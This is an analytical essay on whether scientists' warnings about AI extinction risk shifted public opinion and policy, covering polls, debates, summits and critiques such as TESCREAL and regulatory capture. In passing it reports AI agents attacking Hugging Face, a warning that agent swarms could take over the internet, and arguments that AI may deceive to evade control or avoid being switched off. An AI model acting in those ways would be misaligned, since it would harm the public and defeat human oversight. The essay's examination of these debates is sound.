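By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In August 2023, similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD's *Poll* (2023)).

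This difference more likely arose because many Americans take their view of AI from politicians they trust than because the warnings gave them new information. New information should have made both groups more worried. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Trump then made AI development a national priority and dismissed talk of extinction. Concern among conservatives could also have stayed flat because the warnings raised it while the president lowered it.

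The gap between the parties matters because a measure that only one party wants may not survive the next election, but it is still fairly narrow on extinction. In a Politico poll from mid-September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The parties differ more on speed. About three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

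Other polls that month found that Americans want AI companies to be more careful. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slow development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

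In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Hinton and Bengio warn about both, but loss of control sets their warnings apart, and most of the public does not consider it the bigger worry.

None of these polls can show that scientists caused the worry. They followed a wave of news that included not only Coxon's resignation but also the attack on Hugging Face by agents and a midterm campaign in which data centres had become an issue. The same incidents that frighten the public also prompt scientists to speak, so public fear and scientific warnings would rise together even if nobody listened to the scientists.

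Broader measures of concern about AI changed little between early 2026 and September. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). In late September, a different pollster using slightly different answer options found 64% (Ortutay and Sanders). The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)) and 53% in September. The September warnings may still have raised fear of extinction, which neither question measures.

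Public opinion of AI had worsened before September, and worry about jobs explains this at least as well as fear of extinction. Semafor reported a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade.

Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on what voters ask of politicians. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Perhaps these voters think nothing can be done, or perhaps the danger feels less real to them than everyday concerns such as rent. Either way, a politician reading this poll would not expect to lose many votes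 by ignoring the danger.

### Closer tests of persuasion

In April 2023, YouGov ran a small randomised experiment, a method that can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the news. It asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and randomly varied the wording. Support was 57% among those whose question didn't mention the open letter, and 61% among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks". It was 60% among those who were also given the critics' reply.

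With about 330 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap, so the endorsement had little or no effect. That is a poor result given who signed the letter, but many respondents may have already heard of it, and one sentence in a survey is much weaker exposure than an interview with Hinton on the evening news.

Two live events gave audiences greater exposure to the arguments. On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) put the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a sold-out hall in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. LeCun again trusted engineers to build in safeguards, and Mitchell thought the threat was speculation without evidence.

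Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards a clear majority still supported it, but the opponents had gained 4%, according to the technology blog Global Nerdy, and won because the debate is decided by which side changes more votes. The organisers report that only 3% changed their opinions (Munk Debates (2023)). By either figure, two of the best advocates of the warning lost a little ground after an hour and a half with a sympathetic audience. However, a single audience of ticket buyers is weak evidence about everyone else, and with two thirds already in favour, the supporters had fewer people left to win over than the opponents did.

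The warning did better at Harvard, where there was no opponent on stage. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers people gave before and after the event.

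About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Newcomers' estimates moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

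People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% shows. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. There was no comparison group or follow-up to see whether the change lasted, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

It is also unclear whether the talk improved anyone's beliefs, because that depends on whether Soares or the typical AI researcher is right about the danger. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave 5% on a similar question, which didn't include the assumption that nobody would intervene. The Harvard audience's estimate was ten times higher before the talk, and afterwards it was even further from the researchers' figure and the audience was more confident. Soares is also a full-time campaigner on AI risk rather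 than a leading AI scientist like Hinton, so the result may be weak evidence of how much Hinton's prestige adds.

### Governments in 2023

The warnings have had more success with officials. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to leading AI developers, academics and experts, and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The speech is a documented link between the scientists' words and the agenda of a major government, but it enacted no policy, and the EU had been working on AI law long before the statement.

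Britain went further. In June 2023, eight days after the statement came out, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. He quoted the same sentence in a speech that October, a week before the summit, and named loss of control as an extreme but unlikely risk, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

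Sunak's quotation shows that the scientists supplied at least some of the reasons for the summit. Britain might have held it without them, because it had already set up a £100 million AI taskforce in April and Sunak wanted the country to lead on AI. Still, the Bletchley summit had several lasting results. Britain turned the taskforce into the institute that later tested Claude Mythos 5, and the participating governments asked Bengio to lead the report that became the International AI Safety Report. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set. Of all the responses in 2023, the Bletchley summit best supports Premise 3.

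The evidence that the warnings influenced American policy is mostly that the policy came after them. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report this to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of the models that needed watching included those that could evade human control through deception, which is close to what Bengio and Russell had described to a Senate subcommittee in July. But the order does not cite them, and Biden had other sources. Bruce Reed, the White House official who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

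Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. If the scientists do deserve some credit for the order, they helped bring about a policy that the next president could revoke on his own.

The EU's AI Act is harder to undo. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, so the warnings of 2023 didn't bring it about, but they may have influenced part of what it covers. The final law of 2024 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in an explanatory passage on the most capable general models. The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, so one can trace them from the law to the summit, and from there to Sunak's speech and the scientists' statement. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four dangers, including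 loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

The pause never happened, and most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had expected that it wouldn't. No leading company announced that it would stop training, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched his own AI company in July 2023. Google released Gemini that December, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If only a halt would make the world safe, the warnings have so far failed.

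### The response in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He warned on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. According to the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he set out a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with the commands and values of responsible people. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk also called for a slowdown, Anadolu Agency reported.

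Amodei spoke days after two former Anthropic researchers had gone public. Their departures may have influenced his timing more than his view of the danger, since he had already signed the extinction statement in 2023.

A company that fears its rivals will find it difficult to act on the call to slow down, and competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust rules. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. Anthropic still released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, but 26% thought they were marketing their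 products.

President Trump's position shifted over the same autumn. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Yet on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

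This is a change of tone, and the task force is a real but modest step. It is unclear how much of this the scientists caused. Trump had strong political reasons to act with elections due in November. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. The OpenAI incidents would also have worried any intelligence director, even without the scientists' warnings.

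Some members of Congress want binding rules. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called in September for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill along these lines a year earlier, in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, which would check for dangers including loss of control. The scientists have a traceable connection to this bill, because Blumenthal chaired the July 2023 hearing at which Bengio and Russell testified, and Hawley was the senior Republican on the panel.

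## Do the warnings do harm?

Even if the warnings helped bring about a summit and some safety rules, they could still have done more harm than good. Critics say they distract from the people AI is already hurting, benefit the companies building it, frighten the public, and undermine trust in scientists.

### Distraction from present harms

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege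 that some of us don't have." The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the same complaint when Hinton left Google, asking people to focus on today's problems. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, argued that talk of doomsday also encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

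The distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, that talk of extinction takes up some of it, and that this attention would otherwise go to present harms. The last assumption is the weakest, because a newspaper story about extinction might replace one about football just as easily as one about biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about AI affect readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human existence. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same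 across topics. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. But Hoes and Gilardi found no such drop when they repeated the test with 4,800 new people. Participants also thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

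These results are strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments didn't test whether the warnings take funding or lawmakers' time away from other AI issues, and both are more obviously limited. For example, a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on superintelligence cannot spend it on facial recognition. The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect.

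Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address the question about lawmakers more directly. They divide the distraction argument into claims that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. They find little evidence for any of these claims. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

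One of these philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but anyone can check the examples. The philosophers acknowledge some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Governments moved away from extinction at their AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Brookings welcomed this, arguing that policymakers have limited resources and more urgent AI risks to deal with. If concern about extinction had been crowding out present harms, efforts to address those harms should have gained from the change. But in the United States, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier, including the parts on bias and fraud. Protections against catastrophe and protections against present harms had the same opponents and were lost together. This is a rough test and only one case, but it suggests that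 people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", also argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and blame the machine for what its makers did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the way people describe AI systems influences which roles they let those systems occupy. The worry is reasonable. "Rogue AI attacks company" is a more convenient headline for OpenAI than "OpenAI left a test environment open". Scientists can avoid the problem by naming who is responsible, as the main joint texts did. The pause letter, for example, asked governments to make developers liable for harm.

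Scientists who want the public to worry about AI and support regulation may be more effective if they talk about present harms instead of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

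### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also attack the ideas behind the warnings. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, members of these movements hope to enhance human beings, spread intelligent life through space, or do the most good for the very long-term future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces much of the drive to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition. Gebru and Torres argue that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

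The obvious reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres and Gebru of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin, and of condemning each movement for the worst members of the others. Torres's own view of the danger strengthens this reply. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and calls for a permanent ban on building one, but thinks it is far off.

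A better version of the critique is about what the people giving the warnings want. Torres argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would not count it as extinction if humanity died out after creating worthy "posthuman" successors. Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life, though he doesn't think we face that choice. Most people who hear a warning about extinction assume the speaker wants human beings to survive, so they would want to know this.

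But we learn little from it about Hinton and Bengio. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people can accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism. Bengio's argument that agents have reason to avoid being switched off, for example, doesn't depend on any view about space colonies.

### Who gains from the warnings?

The commercial charge comes in two versions, one about investors and one about regulators.

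Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that people who say their product could end humanity are also saying it is worth an enormous share of society's resources. Serazio makes a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real problems worse.

As the warnings increased, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both increases, because it made investors keen and scientists nervous.

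There is better evidence from before ChatGPT, and it doesn't assume that anyone was cynical. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth). Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety then founded Anthropic. So sincere warnings helped create some of the companies that scientists now warn about, which is probably the most serious harm anyone can attribute to the warnings. It is less clear that further warnings would do the same now that every large investor has heard of AI.

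Andrew Ng told US senators in 2023 that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying in September 2026 that this was happening again. The economic argument is sound, because a safety department that costs $10 million a year is a negligible expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Regulatory capture of this kind has happened in other industries, and Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023.

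SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. If the big companies had wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, they should have supported the bill or asked for a lower threshold. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after amendments. Hinton and Bengio backed it, which is hard to explain if their warnings were part of the big companies' strategy.

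LeCun argues that the warnings do harm whatever the motives behind them. In October 2023 he told Max Tegmark on Twitter that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to companies lobbying against open AI research. He thought that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI, which would itself be a catastrophe. This is a serious objection to some policies, because nobody can recall a model once it has been released for anyone to download, and strict rules could make such releases impossible. Scientists who warn of catastrophe should explain how their proposals would avoid concentrating power. But the objection is to badly designed rules, which a scientist can oppose while still warning of the danger.

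Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun also calls the extinction warnings bad marketing, which fits poorly with the claim that they are a clever sales pitch. Companies could still be impressing investors while alarming customers, or accepting a worse reputation in return for favourable rules. A critic who thinks so needs to say which audience the warning is for and show that the gain from that audience exceeds the loss from the others. Otherwise the charge can explain anything, since a critic could say that a company is protecting its sales when it plays down the danger and boosting them when it admits the danger.

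All of this applies much more to executives than to academics. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks the company leaders who signed the extinction statement why, if they believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they didn't shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. An executive can answer that a rival would carry on regardless, but the executive also profits greatly from that answer. Hinton gave up his job at Google before speaking freely, and Bengio has urged staff to leave the leading companies, which is hard to reconcile with promoting their products. Academics can gain in other ways, such as fame and money for their own projects, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't mean they are promoting OpenAI.

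The people who accuse the warners of commercial motives have interests too. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, borrowed an old story about Prohibition for his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers because they could profit from the ban. In his telling, sincere worriers about AI are the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from competition are the bootleggers. According to Brennan, Andreessen also thinks that people who delay AI have the blood of those it could have saved on their hands. In 2025 his firm helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

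In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist, who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The New York Times* reported the following month that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Andreessen's story about bootleggers fits Andreessen and Sacks as well as it fits Altman, because investors in AI companies profit from light regulation.

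In September 2026 executives also faced the opposite accusation, that they were conspiring to make their products worse. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made it in an antitrust suit, filed in a federal court in California on behalf of paying users nationwide. They claim that the companies mostly coordinated on a single day, 12 September, when leaders of the other three publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals agreeing to slow down, because customers would get less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

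The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has himself said that AI "could kill us all" if society leaves safety to private agreements between the most powerful companies. The suit's allegations have not been proven, but they give executives a reason to be careful about what they say in public, even when they mean it. Professors have no product to hold back and no competitors to collude with, so they can call for a slowdown with much less legal risk.

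### Fear and extreme demands

LeCun has called the warnings a fearmongering campaign. Polls do not show that they have frightened the public as a whole, since about as many Americans worried about AI ending humanity in mid-2025 as in spring 2023. But some people may suffer a great deal even if the average doesn't change. People who work on AI safety have described grief and anxiety about whether their children will grow up. *Wired* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group.

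These harms are real. Doctors also frighten patients with bad news, and we accept this if the diagnosis is sound and the patient can do something about it. A scientist's warning should meet the same conditions, so it should state the uncertainty along with the danger and propose something people can do.

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* is the best test of how far a warning can go. He refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, and said countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He also described how he and his partner grieved when their daughter lost her first tooth, because they thought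 she would not live to grow up.

The next day a Fox News reporter read the prediction at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. Around the same time, someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent such an AI. He replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", and later deleted the message, according to The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023).

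Yudkowsky at least asked for measures consistent with his belief that everyone would die. Critics of the 2023 statement accused its signatories of not asking for measures that matched their warnings. Brennan adds that governments already accept some risk of nuclear war for other purposes, such as supporting Ukraine, and that the permanent ban Torres wants would also need some threat of force behind it.

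But the proposal depends on his near-certainty. At Hinton's 10%, bombing a nuclear power's data centre could easily add more danger than it removes, especially if the country rebuilt it somewhere else. If the forecast is wrong, a warning that persuades a government to take a step like that can do great harm, while a call for safety tests would cost some money and cause some delay. The more dangerous the measures a scientist proposes, the stronger the evidence for the forecast needs to be. Nobody in this debate has evidence strong enough to justify air strikes.

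### Do scientists lose trust by speaking out?

John Kotcher and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2017, with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. In one post he only reported a finding. In the others he warned about health risks, set out the pros and cons of various policies, urged people to act, or asked for a particular policy. Only the post calling for more nuclear power stations clearly lowered his credibility. The post calling for limits on carbon emissions from power stations did not. None of the posts reduced trust in climate scientists in general.

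Scientists can lose trust when they take sides between parties. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of them that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and were over a third less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. But Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found that about half wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, while fewer than a quarter disagreed.

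None of these studies was about AI scientists, so applying them takes some guesswork. They suggest that Hinton can say AI is dangerous and ask for more safety research without losing much credibility, but that demanding a ban on superintelligence is riskier because people disagree about the remedy. Endorsing a party would be riskier still, particularly now that liberals worry about AI more than conservatives do. AI scientists also disagree about the danger more than climate scientists disagree about the climate. When Hinton and LeCun contradict each other on television, people may trust both of them less, but no experiment has measured that.

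### Failed deadlines

Scientists can also lose credibility when they predict something by a certain date and it doesn't happen. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and critics have brought up his prediction ever since. Yudkowsky's record is worse. Truthdig lists his early predictions that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 and that computers would surpass humanity in 2021, a date he soon moved to 2025.

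Ten safe years would refute someone who had said that AI *will* kill everyone by 2036, but they are only slight evidence against a stated risk of 10%. Suppose that Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10% within a decade, and that in 2036 everyone is still alive. He would not have been wrong, because he gave that outcome a 90% probability. A reader who began evenly split between his estimate and one of practically zero should still give his a 47% chance of being the better one.

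Most listeners do not distinguish a warning that something could happen from a prediction that it will. As quoted in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Coxon's warning gave a date ("by the end of the decade") but no probability. If humanity is still here in 2031, many people will remember it as a failed prediction, although he wrote only "could". A forecast of extinction also can't earn its author credit by coming true, because nobody would be alive to give it.

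Scientists can protect themselves by giving a probability whenever they give a date, and by adding predictions about smaller events that people can check within a year or two. The 2026 London declaration included one such prediction, about cyberattacks. Such forecasts let the public see whose judgement is good long before the question of extinction is settled.
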